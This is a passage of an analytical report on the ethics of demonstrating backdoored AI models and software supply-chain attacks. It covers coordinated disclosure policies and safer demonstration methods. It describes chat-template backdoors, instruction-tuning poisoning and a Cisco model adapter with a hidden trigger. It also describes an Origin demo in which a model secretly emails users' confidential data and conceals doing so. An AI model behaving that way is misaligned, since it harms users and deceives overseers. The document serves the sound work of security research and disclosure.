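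The researchers had a valid reason for secrecy, since reviewers who expect a trick will look harder. But that reason justifies secrecy only if no other experiment could answer the question. The programme committee of the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, which had accepted the paper, suggested a controlled experiment on a simulated open-source project. It believed this would have had equal or greater scientific value and much less potential for harm (IEEE S&P, 2021). The committee also found that the live test had produced weak evidence, because developers had rejected the faulty patches for various reasons, some of which may have had nothing to do with the planted bugs.

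Ethics review did not prevent any of this, partly because it came too late. The researchers applied to their university's board only after people had objected to the paper's abstract on Twitter, and the board decided that the work was not research on human subjects. IEEE S&P later found that the board had received too little detail about the experiment, and admitted that the conference had been wrong to let the researchers seek a ruling afterwards. Its committee never agreed on whether the developers were research subjects, but had "no doubt" that the study violated the autonomy of other people it affected. The researchers withdrew the paper before the committee could vote on retracting it.

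A board's approval would not have been enough either. IEEE S&P notes that such boards may know nothing about problems specific to security research, such as how to disclose a flaw, and that researchers outside US universities may not have a board at all. Many demonstrations of backdoored models come from small companies and individuals, who may also lack one. They can still ask someone with no stake in the result to review the plan before they upload anything.

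The kernel developers' anger grew in April 2021, when the Minnesota group sent new patches from an unrelated research project. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, took them for another experiment and announced a ban on contributions from the university. Developers then re-examined the group's earlier work, including 190 patches that the researchers said they had submitted honestly. The advisory board thanked 85 developers for the review, according to a reader's count in a comment below LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021).

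Kroah-Hartman, signing as Greg KH (2021), replied to the apology that there was nothing further to discuss until the university had taken the steps the Linux Foundation had demanded. The maintainers had also made mistakes. One announcement described commits from Minnesota addresses as submitted in "bad faith", although only the 2020 experiment involved deliberate deception. Cook (2021), a member of the advisory board, agreed that the wording should have separated deliberate flaws from accidental ones.

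Some LWN readers thought the reaction excessive. One objected to comparisons with the Nuremberg Code, the rules on medical experiments drawn up after the Second World War, and pointed out that employers send staff fake phishing emails without asking them first. Another reader replied that somebody senior authorises those tests, and that employees have usually accepted terms covering the use of work systems. The first reader was right that wasting a reviewer's time is far less serious than secretly giving someone a drug, but the test still needed permission, and nobody in charge of the kernel had given it.

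Under the *Researcher Guidelines* since added to the Linux kernel documentation, anyone may study public code and mailing lists, but experiments on developers require their explicit agreement and full disclosure. Developers have consented to receive patches sent in good faith, which excludes patches with intentional flaws. Model hubs could use the same distinction. Someone who opens an account to download models expects some of them to be bad, but has not agreed to receive one that a researcher sabotaged for an experiment.

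### Birsan's tests and their imitators

Permission is easier to arrange when the subject of a test is a company. In February 2021, the security researcher Alex Birsan disclosed a test that had begun the year before. Birsan had published packages on public registries under the names of companies' internal packages, and the companies' tools fetched the public ones by mistake. Through this attack, now called dependency confusion, Birsan's test code reached more than 35 firms, including Apple, Microsoft and Netflix.

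Birsan wrote that "every single organization targeted during this research has provided permission", either through a public bug bounty programme or in a private agreement. Gooding (2025), in *The Risks of Misguided Research in Supply Chain Security*, quotes this statement along with Birsan's request that nobody try such a test without authorisation. Consistent with the statement, Birsan earned more than $130,000 through bounties and pre-approved testing arrangements, according to MacRumors' *Researcher Breaches Systems of Over 35 Companies* (2021). A later payment does not prove that a company foresaw this particular test, but it suggests that the company considered the work within its rules.

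A bounty programme also solves part of the problem that the Minnesota researchers could not. The company agrees in advance to certain kinds of tests without knowing their timing or form, so its staff and systems behave normally. Organisations that publish models could give the same standing permission for tests of their names or release procedures. That permission would not cover the public, because a company cannot accept risks on behalf of strangers who install the same package on their own machines.

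The companies' permission did not bind the registries either. After the attack became public, a GitHub spokesperson said the company would continue removing proofs of concept submitted to npm for research, according to The Daily Swig's *Open source software repositories play 'whack-a-mole'*. The registries had good reason to object, because they had to deal with the aftermath.

Imitators appeared within 48 hours of Birsan's disclosure, and in less than a month they had put more than 5,000 packages on npm and PyPI. The wave was less criminal than that number suggests. Sonatype's *PyPI and npm Flooded With Over 5,000 Dependency Confusion Copycats* attributes nearly 5,000 of the packages to one person or group, who claimed to be drawing attention to such attacks. As far as Sonatype had found, these packages only contacted a server in Tokyo. But they still caused harm, because PyPI's administrators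 had to remove 3,653 of them, and one had taken the name of a forthcoming release by CuPy, a real software project.

Other imitators were more dangerous. Some packages copied files containing scrambled passwords or records of the commands a user had typed. Many npm packages carried a notice saying they were for security research only, but also opened a connection that let someone else control the computer. A Sonatype researcher told The Daily Swig that the notices might be meant to fool analysts. These packages are direct evidence that uploaders attach research labels to harmful code, which JFrog's account of the similar model uploads only suggested.

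Birsan's live test doesn't deserve all the blame for this, since a written description would also have taught imitators the method. Still, the test's success at Apple and Microsoft probably made the method more tempting, and PyPI's administrators, not the companies that had approved the test, had to remove thousands of packages.

### Snyk and Cursor

Snyk, a company that sells security tools, tried a similar test in January 2025 without the target's authorisation. It suspected that Cursor, an AI code editor, might fetch some of its built-in extensions from npm, so its researchers published packages there under the extensions' names. A researcher at another firm spotted the packages and raised the alarm.

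Snyk's chief technology officer defended the test in *Snyk Security Labs Testing Update* (Allan, 2025). Allan explained that the packages' descriptions identified them as tests by Snyk and gave an email address. Their code was short and undisguised, and Snyk planned to leave them up for only 24 hours. When installed, they sent Snyk the computer's name, the username and the current directory. Later versions also sent environment variables, which are settings that programs read from the computer and often include passwords or access keys. Allan said the extra data was needed to distinguish Cursor's machines from automated scanners that download and run new packages.

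These precautions made the packages easy to trace but did little to protect anyone who ran them. Cursor's build system would not have read the label. Snyk also had to filter out scanners, so it knew that machines outside the test might run its code. Allan told SecurityWeek, in *Snyk Says 'Malicious' NPM Packages Part of Research Project*, that no one had picked the packages up, and he said elsewhere that Snyk had received no sensitive data. Snyk found no sign that Cursor was vulnerable.

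Gooding calls the test reckless and argues that a proof of concept can record harmless data locally instead of sending real secrets to its maker. Gooding writes for Socket, which competes with Snyk, and the article promotes Socket's approach. But Snyk admits to collecting the environment variables, so that criticism doesn't depend on trusting a rival. Snyk could not have learned from local records whether a distant machine had installed the package, so the package had to send something back. The computer's name might have been enough to start a conversation with Cursor, at far less risk than a copy of its environment variables.

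Allan noted that Cursor encourages people to report flaws and has a channel for it. An invitation to report flaws is weaker than permission to look for them by running code on a company's machines. Gooding quotes a Cursor developer as saying that the company had not hired Snyk and that Snyk apologised after Cursor contacted it. SecurityWeek attributes the report of an apology to someone claiming to work at Cursor, and Allan's post contains no apology. The developer also explained that Cursor never uploads these extensions to any registry. Snyk could have learned this by emailing Cursor, which would have made the experiment unnecessary.

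### Asking the hub first

Digregorio and colleagues requested and received explicit permission from the model hub Hugging Face before uploading any malicious models to it. They wanted to test whether its scanners would catch model files that exploited the loading flaws they had discovered. They ran the test several weeks after the flaws had become public, so the uploads did not reveal a new weakness to attackers.

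Asking Hugging Face first weakened the researchers' evidence little, if at all. A kernel developer who knows about a test will read patches more suspiciously, but a scanner runs the same checks whether or not its owner knows. Hugging Face could in theory have adjusted its scanners in advance, yet they still marked two of the malicious files "Safe". Researchers who test a hub's automatic defences therefore have no good scientific reason not to tell the hub. Mithril's claim that a hub could not detect its edited model was also about automatic testing, and Mithril could have asked Hugging Face to try.

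Hugging Face could readily approve a test of its own scanners, but it is less clear whether a hub can consent for its users. *The Menlo Report* accepts that a platform may sometimes consent for its customers when researchers cannot practicably ask each one, and it treats the terms of service those customers agreed to as relevant. Terms that grant only a general right to host and distribute uploads would be a poor basis for consent to an experiment on users. The employer in the phishing example has a stronger claim to act for its staff, and can also tell all of them afterwards. The hub's permission for an unannounced test would still be worth having, because the hub would at least know which file to remove if something went wrong.

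Researchers can also study people's trust in models without exposing anyone to a dangerous file. Digregorio and colleagues surveyed 62 volunteers about loading shared models, and did not mention that the study was about security because this might have influenced the answers. Among the 53 with relevant experience, the average comfort rating for a piece of loading code rose from 4.5 to 7.8 out of 10 when a setting called "safe mode" was switched on, and 39 said they would feel more comfortable loading models from a hub with security scanners. The sample was small, and people may not do at work what they say in a survey. But these volunteers knew they were in a study, and their answers are better evidence of misplaced trust than PoisonGPT's 40 anonymous downloads.

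### What the law covers

Permission also matters legally, because computer misuse laws depend largely on authorisation. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to knowingly transmit a program, information, code or command and thereby intentionally damage a protected computer without authorisation. In practice, protected computers include almost any computer connected to the internet. The Act defines damage as impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information, which clearly covers a load-time payload that deletes files, if its maker intended that result. An openly labelled demonstration would be harder to prosecute under this provision, because the label suggests that the uploader did not intend to cause damage. Other provisions of the Act cover unauthorised access and could apply to a payload that sends back private data.

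Some offences under the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 do not require an intention to cause harm. Section 3 covers acts that a person knows are unauthorised, if they intend to impair a computer's operation or are reckless about doing so. Section 3A makes it an offence to supply an article, including a program or data, believing that it is likely to be used to commit or assist a computer misuse offence. A researcher who published a working payload expecting criminals to use it could therefore risk prosecution despite a good motive. As of 2025, the Act had no general defence for good-faith security research.

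US federal charging policy has been more encouraging since May 2022, when the Department of Justice announced that prosecutors should not charge good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The policy defines such research as accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw in good faith. Birsan's tests fit that definition better than uploading a payload and leaving strangers to open it does. The policy does not affect civil claims under the Act, as Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research* notes. EFF, a digital-rights group, adds in *DOJ's New CFAA Policy is a Good Start* (2022) that researchers still face state anti-hacking laws, some even broader than the federal one. An ethics board's waiver of consent does not protect a researcher where the law itself requires authorisation.

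These laws are hard to apply to a model that only produces bad text. Uploading PoisonGPT's weights transmits data, but a false answer about the moon landing does not obviously impair the computer that displays it, because the computer is still running the model correctly. The case would be less clear if an automated system wrote the false answers into a hospital's records, since someone could argue that this impaired the integrity of the data. BadSeek is closer to the conduct these laws were written for, because the script it inserts could run on the computers of people who visit the finished website. Even then, a court would have to decide how much of the responsibility belongs to a developer who ignored the warning and published the code.

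Other areas of law could matter more for bad text. A false name might lead to a trade mark claim, and someone injured by a model's medical advice might sue for negligence. A hub's permission to host the model would not prevent either claim.

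## Does coordinated vulnerability disclosure fit a backdoored model?

Under coordinated vulnerability disclosure, a researcher who finds a software security flaw reports it privately to whoever can fix it and publishes after a fixed or agreed delay. This works well for flaws in the software around a model, and it gives researchers a sensible way to warn model makers and hubs about a new kind of attack. But the procedure assumes that people are already using the flawed product, while a backdoored model built as a demonstration does not endanger the public until its maker releases it.

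### From private report to publication

CERT/CC, the CERT Coordination Center, passes reports between researchers and vendors, the companies or groups responsible for a product. According to its *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, once CERT/CC accepts a report, it contacts the vendor and plans to publish 45 days after the first attempt at contact, or on another date negotiated with the researcher. If the vendor replies, CERT/CC helps develop and test a patch. Where possible, other companies that build on the product receive the patch privately before the public learns of the flaw. If the vendor doesn't reply, CERT/CC tries to warn those companies itself, sends the vendor a reminder and then publishes anyway.

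A vendor therefore can't prevent publication by ignoring the report. Some policies also cover vendors that refuse to act. Under VulnCheck's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, the security firm's usual timeline may no longer apply once a vendor says it will neither fix the flaw nor issue a warning.

Deadlines differ, and two important ones changed in November 2026. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* keeps the 45-day rule. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for unknown flaws in widely used software, announced shorter deadlines on 13 November, as Silvanovich explained in *Policy and Disclosure* (2026). On 16 November, the AI company Anthropic changed its deadlines for flaws it reports to others in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026).

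| Organisation | Time from report to publication | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days, with or without a patch | Sooner for especially serious flaws or those under attack; later if a standard has to change |
| Project Zero | 90 days; 60 from 2 February 2027; 30 from 3 January 2028 | Flaws already public or under attack; a vendor's request; rare hardware cases |
| Anthropic | 90 days; from 1 January 2027, 30 for high- and critical-severity flaws and 45 for the rest | Seven days for flaws under attack; longer for software that is hard to update |
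| VulnCheck | 120 days | Seven days for flaws under attack |

The international standard ISO/IEC 29147 (ISO/IEC, 2018) gives vendors guidance on receiving reports and telling users about fixes, rather than setting a countdown for researchers. ISO/IEC confirmed the 2018 edition in May 2024. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 30111, covers the vendor's work between receiving a report and telling users about a fix.

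Researchers can also publish in stages. Willis (2025) announced a trial in which Project Zero publicly lists a flaw within about a week of reporting it. The list names the vendor, the product and the deadline but gives no technical details.

### How long should a researcher wait?

Supporters of full disclosure want researchers to publish flaws at once, so that users can protect themselves and vendors cannot quietly leave the flaws unfixed. Supporters of delay reply that this tells attackers about a flaw before anyone can install a fix. CERT/CC rejects both immediate publication and indefinite silence. It warns that announcing a flaw nobody is exploiting may not serve public safety, but adds that without a responsible way to publish, people who find flaws often feel they must go public to force vendors to act.

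AI has strengthened the case for speed. Silvanovich reports that Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year, and attackers have similar tools. Anthropic says different people increasingly find the same flaw independently, so a researcher can no longer expect it to stay private for months. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes an embargo that broke down within hours because outsiders had found and published the same class of flaw, and Microsoft confirmed attacks within 24 hours.

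The companies disagree about how long to wait after a patch before publishing the details of a flaw. Under its 90+30 policy, which applied until November, Project Zero waited 30 days. Silvanovich has dropped that wait because attackers can use AI to work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately. Anthropic still plans to wait 30 days, down from 45, before it shares full technical details.

Vendors told Project Zero that suddenly shortening its disclosure deadlines would expose users while companies were still improving their processes. They also said it could push them to fix the flaws Project Zero reported before more serious ones, or to give up on deadlines they could not meet. In response, Project Zero phased the change in. Fox (2026) argues in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse* that AI's speed does not remove the need for a process based on people and trust.

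Project Zero's own records support the vendors' worry. Its *Reporting Transparency* listed 57 reports from 2026 as resolved by early November, only 19 of them within 30 days. At that pace, two thirds would miss the 2028 deadline. Another six reports had passed 90 days without a fix, five of them about Google's own Android and Pixel products.

The argument for disclosing quickly applies only partly to backdoored models. An attacker may well think of the same method as a researcher, so keeping the method secret for long protects little. But if a checkpoint exists only on the researcher's computer, nobody else can find it independently and developers can't download it by mistake, although someone could build a similar model.

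### Who could fix it?

Whether a delay helps depends on who can use the time. The table compares four situations that can involve a backdoored or malicious model.

| What the researcher has | Who acts as the vendor | What a fix would be | What a delay protects |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flaw in a hub's scanner | The hub, or the company that supplies the scanner | An improved check and a new scan of stored files | Users, while attackers don't know how to avoid detection |
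| A weakness in software that runs models | The software's maintainers | A new version for users to install | Users, until the new version is ready |
| A backdoor in someone else's model | The publisher, or the hub and hosting services if the publisher planted it | Withdrawal or a clean replacement, and a warning to people with copies | Users from strangers who might learn the trigger, but not from whoever planted it |
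| A backdoored model that the researcher built | The researcher | Not releasing the model, or taking it down | Nobody, while the model stays private |

A scanner flaw fits the procedure well. The hub can fix its scanner without waiting for millions of users to install an update, though it may still need time to rescan old files. Hugging Face uses scanners from other companies, so it isn't always obvious who should receive the report. If a researcher published the flaw before reporting it, attackers could use it while the hub was still deciding whom to ask for a fix.

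Coordinated disclosure fits software that runs models even better, because this software resembles the products for which security researchers developed the procedure. In May 2024, a researcher disclosed a flaw in llama-cpp-python, a tool for running language models, that let a malicious chat template execute code. The maintainers fixed it in version 0.2.72, so users could check their version number to see whether they were protected. Digregorio and colleagues found the first officially recognised flaws in the "safe mode" of Keras, a widely used machine-learning tool, and have since published their exploits and malicious model files for other researchers. Publishing such files is easier to justify once a fix exists, because users can install it and the files should then fail.

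Coordinated disclosure usually starts with a report to the publisher, which may be a mistake when a researcher finds a backdoor in someone else's model. An honest publisher whose training data was poisoned needs the report, but one who planted the backdoor could use the warning to move the model or destroy evidence. If the publisher might be responsible, the researcher should first report the backdoor to the hub and to any hosting service that offers the model.

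Keeping a backdoor secret for long also makes less sense than it does for an ordinary flaw, because whoever planted the backdoor already knows the trigger and can use it. The seven-day deadlines for flaws under attack fit better than the 45- or 90-day ones, even if nobody has seen the backdoor used. A researcher could follow Project Zero's staged approach, naming the model quickly but withholding the trigger. Users would know to stop using the model, but other attackers would still have to find the trigger.

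Even a clean replacement would take time to reach everyone. Willis makes the same point about computer chips, where a fix passes from one company to another before it reaches a customer's device. A replacement model may have to pass through someone who compressed the original and a service that hosts the compressed version. Releasing it could also help attackers, because they can compare its weights with those of the backdoored version. Entrants in Jane Street's contest made progress with the same kind of comparison, though it might not reveal the trigger.

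A backdoored model that the researcher built has no outside vendor and no patch to wait for. If a researcher trains a model like BadSeek, tells Hugging Face about it and waits 90 days before uploading it, a developer who loads it without reading its card is in as much danger as if the researcher had uploaded it immediately.

The wait could help if Hugging Face used it to build a detector or a warning that reached programs loading the model by name. But that work would respond to the attack method, and a detailed private report with a test copy could prompt it too. Researchers can therefore use coordinated disclosure to decide when to publish a paper on the method, but it cannot by itself justify publicly hosting a working example.

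Software security has long separated disclosing a flaw from publishing an exploit, the working code that shows how to use it. When CERT/CC adopted its 45-day rule in October 2000, it said it would continue to withhold exploits, Government Technology reported. Many researchers do publish exploits after a patch is released. The usual defence is that people who have updated are safe and others can install the patch. Users of an uploaded backdoored model have no patch to install and can only delete the model once they learn what it is.

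CERT/CC accepts that publication puts pressure on vendors. A paper and a recorded demonstration can create that pressure without the risk that an upload adds for users, who have no say in what the hub does. A demonstrator might answer that hubs ignore written reports and act only when a live model embarrasses them. That may happen, but a hub's silence doesn't justify putting its users at risk.

### The chat-template reports

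A team from Pillar Security and Fujitsu tried to follow coordinated disclosure in June 2025, but neither company it approached accepted that there was something to fix. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* describes how the team hid backdoors in models' chat templates. Across 18 models, the trigger cut accuracy on factual questions from 90% to 15% on average. In a test with a mock shop and invented card data, such a backdoor could also make an AI shopping agent leak payment details.

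The team reported the attack to Hugging Face on 6 June. Five days later the company acknowledged the report and asked for more information, and the team sent a detailed account of how the site's interface contributed to the risk. On 13 June, Hugging Face decided that the behaviour was not a vulnerability in its system. It attributed the behaviour to how templates are displayed and planned no immediate change, but said it would consider the issue in future versions.

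On 20 June the team wrote to LM Studio, whose program lets people run models on their own computers. LM Studio replied the same day that users are responsible for reviewing and trusting the models they download.

Hugging Face reasonably argued that templates were working as designed. They need conditions and instructions, and banning those would break ordinary models. But a hub could still warn about suspicious templates, as it does about suspicious code. The team released a tool that compares a model's template with the one its original publisher supplied. This would raise false alarms, because many organisations customise templates for legitimate reasons, but showing users the difference would help them more than a clean scan result.

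In its reply, LM Studio expects too much of its users. In April 2026, Hugging Face hosted 3,130 different templates in the most common format for compressed models, and a template can run to hundreds of lines. Few people who want a chatbot on a laptop can check one. The team's summaries of both replies also leave out the companies' full reasoning. CERT/CC posts vendors' own statements in its notices, even when the vendors disagree with its assessment, and including the companies' statements would have been useful here.

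The team decided to publish, and included the correspondence to show that the companies knew about the attack and had not fixed it. This decision was sound because neither company had promised a fix that would have justified more secrecy, and a public description lets developers inspect the templates they already use. By the time the paper appeared in 2026, every deadline in the table of policies had passed.

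The team could have notified more developers before going public. The backdoors worked in four programs for running models (llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang), but the paper's ethics statement mentions reports only to Hugging Face and LM Studio. A coordinator such as CERT/CC might have passed the report to the developers of those four programs, though it might also have declined the case, since its policy allows it to turn down reports where it can add little.

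The team's reports to the companies left open whether it should have uploaded anything. To test Hugging Face's scanners, the team uploaded poisoned model files to the hub. The scan of a backdoored copy of the language model Phi-4 finished without a warning, and the team kept a screenshot as evidence. The main text describes several uploaded models, later removed "to minimize harm and preserve our anonymity", but the ethics statement describes one, removed immediately after the test. The discrepancy matters because the number of files and their time online affect how many strangers could have downloaded one.

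Taking the files down quickly was much safer than leaving them up, and the team says it never used the outside addresses in the uploaded file against real users. But Digregorio and colleagues had shown that researchers can ask Hugging Face for permission to run this kind of test, and the team mentions no such request in its ethics statement. Its wish for anonymity may explain this. Anonymity also meant that a user who found a file could not easily have learned who was responsible for it.

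The team withheld ready-made poisoned copies of the 18 models, saying that releasing them would add unnecessary risk. It did release the backdoored templates and a tool that can insert one into a model file in under a minute. Withholding the finished files mainly protects people who might otherwise download one by accident, as with the weights that Draganov and colleagues withheld.

### Advance warning to model makers

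Researchers can warn companies about an attack even when they have found no flaw in a particular product. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (Wan, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) showed that about 100 poisoned training examples could make a model misjudge text containing a chosen phrase, such as "James Bond". The researchers sent advance copies to the developers of many popular chatbots and similar models so that the developers could consider safeguards before attackers read about the method.

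The recipients could use the time before publication to start protecting their next models with defences that Wan and colleagues had tested. In one test, removing the 6.3% of training examples that the model fit least well removed half of the poisoned ones. After retraining, the model still misjudged 35.2% of the test texts, compared with 92.8% in the main experiment without the defence, and its ordinary accuracy fell by three percentage points.

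Wan and colleagues experimented on open models and datasets, so they did not have to poison a real company's training data. They published their code. The advance copies gave model makers a head start on the method, which did not require exposing any user to a poisoned model.

In a more recent case, Das (2026), a researcher at RUDRA Cybersecurity, announced a conference talk about a backdoored adapter for Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct, a Cisco language model for security work. The adapter adds only 136 kilobytes of weights, and a hidden phrase triggers the backdoor. Das's team reported it to Cisco's product security team. According to Das, Cisco uses the model in Cisco XDR and in an AI assistant for Splunk, products that companies use to detect attacks. The talk took place on 5 November 2026, and its announcement does not mention any response from Cisco.

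Cisco may have had little to fix in the model itself, because the backdoor was in weights that Das's team added. Anyone can attach extra weights to an open model, and a new version of Foundation-Sec would not stop that. Cisco could protect its products by checking the model's structure when it receives the model and again when a product loads it. Das recommends both checks and says that a publisher's signature proves where a model came from but doesn't prove what its weights do.

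The private report was therefore worthwhile, even if the adapter is better described as an attack on Cisco's model than a flaw in it. It gave Cisco a chance to check its systems before an audience heard about the method. The report would not have justified posting the adapter publicly, and the announcement does not mention a public copy.

### Reporting flaws in AI systems

Several researchers have proposed reporting procedures designed for AI. In *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) argue that the rules for software vulnerabilities do not cover many of the ways a model can fail. They propose more detailed model cards, so that someone reporting a flaw can compare the model's behaviour with its stated purpose, and an independent panel to settle disputes. Such a panel would have been useful in the chat-template case, where Hugging Face itself decided whether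 the report described a problem with its site.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) focuses on outside researchers. It proposes standard report forms, disclosure programmes that accept more than conventional security flaws, and legal protection for people who test systems in good faith. It also proposes shared infrastructure for sending a report to everyone it may affect. This would help most when someone finds a backdoor in a popular model, because the people who compressed, retrained or hosted it may have no contact with its original publisher.

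Neither a better reporting form nor legal protection for researchers gives a demonstrator a reason to upload a backdoored model. The form would help a researcher describe the trigger and the harmful behaviour, and legal protection would make it safer to send the form to a company. Both would make private reporting easier, which weakens the claim that only a public stunt will get attention.

Existing databases record some of these problems, but not in one place. The CVE list, which assigns numbers to publicly known flaws in products, includes the template flaw in llama-cpp-python and the weaknesses that Digregorio and colleagues found in Keras, because a maintainer can fix the software. It is a poor fit for a single poisoned checkpoint, which can misbehave even when all the software on a computer is up to date. The chat-template team notes that its own backdoors still work after users install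 the llama-cpp-python fix.

Other catalogues record attacks and incidents. MITRE's ATLAS, a collection of methods for attacking AI systems, has a case study of malicious models that the firm ReversingLabs found on Hugging Face. The AI Incident Database has an entry for PoisonGPT. These accounts can be useful to security teams, but developers' software needs a list of specific files to avoid.

An entry in such a list would be easiest to write for a demonstration, because its maker knows the original model, the trigger, the planted behaviour and the exact files. Someone who discovers a backdoor in another person's model may know only a single unusual prompt and the strange answer it produced.

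## Which safer ways of showing a backdoor work, and against which harms?

Researchers can show that a backdoor works without giving every visitor a copy of the model. Private and gated repositories limit who gets the files, and a hosted demo keeps them on the owner's server. Labels and harmless payloads reduce the damage when strangers get a copy. No single measure prevents every harm of a public upload, and some protect people less than they appear to.

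### Private repositories

Researchers can test some of a hub's defences from a private repository, where strangers cannot download the files. Researchers tested Hugging Face's scanner this way in 2024. According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, the hub runs a malware scanner on every file in a user's repositories each time the user saves a change, and the result can take a few minutes to appear. A researcher can record the result and delete the files.

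This doesn't work for every scanner on the site. Hugging Face also runs Protect AI's scanner, Guardian, on files in public repositories. The scanner described in Palo Alto Networks' *Scan a Hugging Face Model* doesn't support private Hugging Face repositories either, and the company tells customers to download such models and scan them locally. A local scan shows whether the software catches the file, but not what warning Hugging Face would display. A researcher who needs to test the warning has a good reason to ask Hugging Face for help, as Digregorio and colleagues did.

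When the files are private, readers also have to rely on the few people the owner invites to see them. That is acceptable for a scanner test, because the hub can repeat it, but less acceptable for a claim about a model that nobody else has.

### How a gate works

A gated model has a public page, but users must log in and agree to share their username and email address before they can download the files. Under the default setting described in Hugging Face's *Gated models*, the hub then grants access automatically. The owner can instead choose to accept or reject each request manually.

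Users can request access only in a browser, so a program can't accept the conditions for them. Once they have access, their programs can download the model with a token, a code that identifies their account. The warning therefore appears only once, to the person who requests access. If that person builds the model into a company's software, colleagues may never see the warning.

The owner can download a list of each requester's username, profile name, email address, time of request and status. The owner can also ask for the requester's country, employer or intended use, and add checkboxes. But requesters supply their own details and answers, and Hugging Face's guide describes no check that these are true. Under automatic approval, someone could get access with a false name and a new email account.

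Manual approval lets the owner check applicants, but it makes more work for everyone. In *Gated Models*, a post on the company's forum, a member of a Stanford laboratory that shares medical models explains that applicants must provide details such as valid ethics training. The laboratory rejects forms with errors, but it could not enter a reason on the website, and reasons it sent by program did not appear on the applicant's page. An honest researcher could therefore be rejected without knowing what to correct.

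No technical barrier stops an approved user from uploading the model elsewhere. The owner can withdraw anyone's access, but this only prevents further downloads. The access conditions can forbid redistribution, which gives the owner grounds for a complaint, and the list of approved users shows who might have leaked the file. An owner who forbids redistribution should also choose a licence that doesn't permit it. BadSeek's Apache 2.0 licence does, so gating BadSeek without changing the licence would give users contradictory terms.

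### Huntr's test files

A gated repository can restrict access to a file to a single reviewer. The bounty programme Huntr pays researchers for reporting security flaws in AI systems. Huntr's *New top bounty* offers up to $1,500 for flaws involving pickle files and up to $3,000 for other model formats. A reviewer usually needs a file that triggers the flaw, but strangers should not have it before a fix exists. Some researchers therefore upload the file to a gated Hugging Face repository and approve only the reviewing account, protectai-bot.

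*Gated security PoC artifact* is the public page for a gated proof-of-concept file. The uploader names the file format, gives the status of the report and asks everyone except the assigned reviewer not to request access. The explanation of the exploit is in the private report. Hugging Face still shows its standard panel for asking a hosting company to support the model, which is inappropriate because the uploader describes the file as "not a usable model".

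The arrangement has failed at least once, according to 01data-ai's *ProtectAI / Huntr PoC Repository Index*, which began as a placeholder when the hunter could not give protectai-bot gated access. The process later started working again, and the page now links to 14 test repositories. Their titles identify the affected software and, in several cases, the faulty function. Gating the files doesn't hide the titles, so a hunter who wants to protect users before a fix should also choose a neutral title.

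Hunters seem to follow a shared practice more than a published rule. Neither Huntr's public submission page nor its participation terms includes an instruction to use a gate, though the submission form requires a login. The page for *Model-File-Vulnerability PoCs*, another collection intended for Huntr, showed no gate. Its card describes the files as malicious and lists the bug each one triggers. Unless the maintainers had already fixed those bugs, the uploader was giving attackers information a private report is supposed to protect.

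Huntr stopped accepting reports about open-source software on 30 June 2026 but kept the model-file programme open, and plans to turn it into a series of contests eventually. It aims to review model-file reports within 45 days.

The private reports have improved public scanning. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* (2025) states that the programme received more than 200 reports in about six months, which the company used to improve Guardian, whose results appear on Hugging Face. Guardian was also warning users about models affected by a serious flaw in Keras before the flaw became public. Protect AI was promoting its own product and does not say how many attacks the reports helped to catch, but the Keras case shows that a hub can protect its users against a new attack while the details are still secret.

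Huntr is a less obvious place to report a weight-level backdoor. Its programme lists backdoors as one of two main categories, but defines the flaws it wants as problems in how a file format stores a model. A backdoor that makes a model give a false answer about the moon landing is stored as ordinary numbers in a file format that works correctly. Huntr also invites reports that don't fit its categories, so a researcher could still submit one.

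The larger drawback is losing control over the findings. Under Huntr's *Participation Terms*, hunters assign their rights in a report to Palo Alto Networks, which acquired Huntr in July 2025. Hunters keep a right to use the work for non-commercial research and teaching, but agree "not to disclose any Contribution to any third party". Publishing a paper would seem to require such disclosure, so a researcher should get written permission before submitting. Under the *Participation Guidelines*, Huntr's older rules for open-source software, reports were queued for publication after 90 days. Huntr promises no publication date for reports in the model-file programme.

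### Demos in a server or a browser

A hosted demo prevents accidental deployment better than a gated download because visitors never receive the model file. They can still compare the model's answers with and without the trigger. The owner can limit the number of requests, record misuse and switch the demo off.

Visitors to a demo page cannot tell whether the model's weights are responsible for what they see. A reader of Shankar's article on BadSeek commented that they had produced something similar by changing only the system prompt, and the same method would work behind any demo page. A prompt-based imitation is therefore a very safe teaching aid, since no backdoored model exists to leak. But a demo is weak evidence for a research claim unless someone independent has examined the model. A few reviewers with gated access could do this, and the public would still need only the demo.

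In June 2026, Origin, the company behind the adapter that copies confidential drug data, tried a different arrangement, in which a small backdoored model runs inside the visitor's web browser. Writing for Origin in *The Mole in the Model*, Kaplan (2026) describes training an adapter for a half-billion-parameter model on about 200 invented examples. Half are ordinary conversations about pharmaceuticals. In the other half, the assistant emails the user's confidential data to an outside address, then gives a helpful answer that doesn't mention the email.

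The email tool in the demo is a dummy that sends nothing, so a visitor can type a prompt and see the model try to send the data without losing any. This shows more than a false sentence in a chat window would, because the danger comes from what the model does with its tools. Kaplan also includes a recorded example with two views, one showing the user's conversation and the other the hidden email. Many readers will learn enough from the recording that they never need to run the model.

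The sandbox does not keep the weights from visitors, because the browser downloads about 460 megabytes of them and someone with modest technical skill could save the files. Kaplan also published the model and its training code on GitHub, so keeping the weights secret was never the aim. If someone connected that model to a real email tool, the dummy one would no longer protect anyone. The model learned the outside address, and Kaplan does not say who controls the address's domain. Using a reserved domain, as Bulut did, would have demonstrated the same thing and kept stolen data from reaching anyone.

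Origin sells software that monitors what AI agents do on a company's computers, and Kaplan ends the article by recommending that approach. He argues that watching a model's actions is the "one thing" left to defenders. This is overstated, since researchers have found some backdoors by examining weights, but the demo doesn't depend on the sales pitch.

Browser demos suit small models, and Kaplan warns that this one is deliberately weak and may not always perform as described. Anyone demonstrating a larger model will usually have to pay for a server, as Shankar did for BadSeek.

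### Harmless payloads

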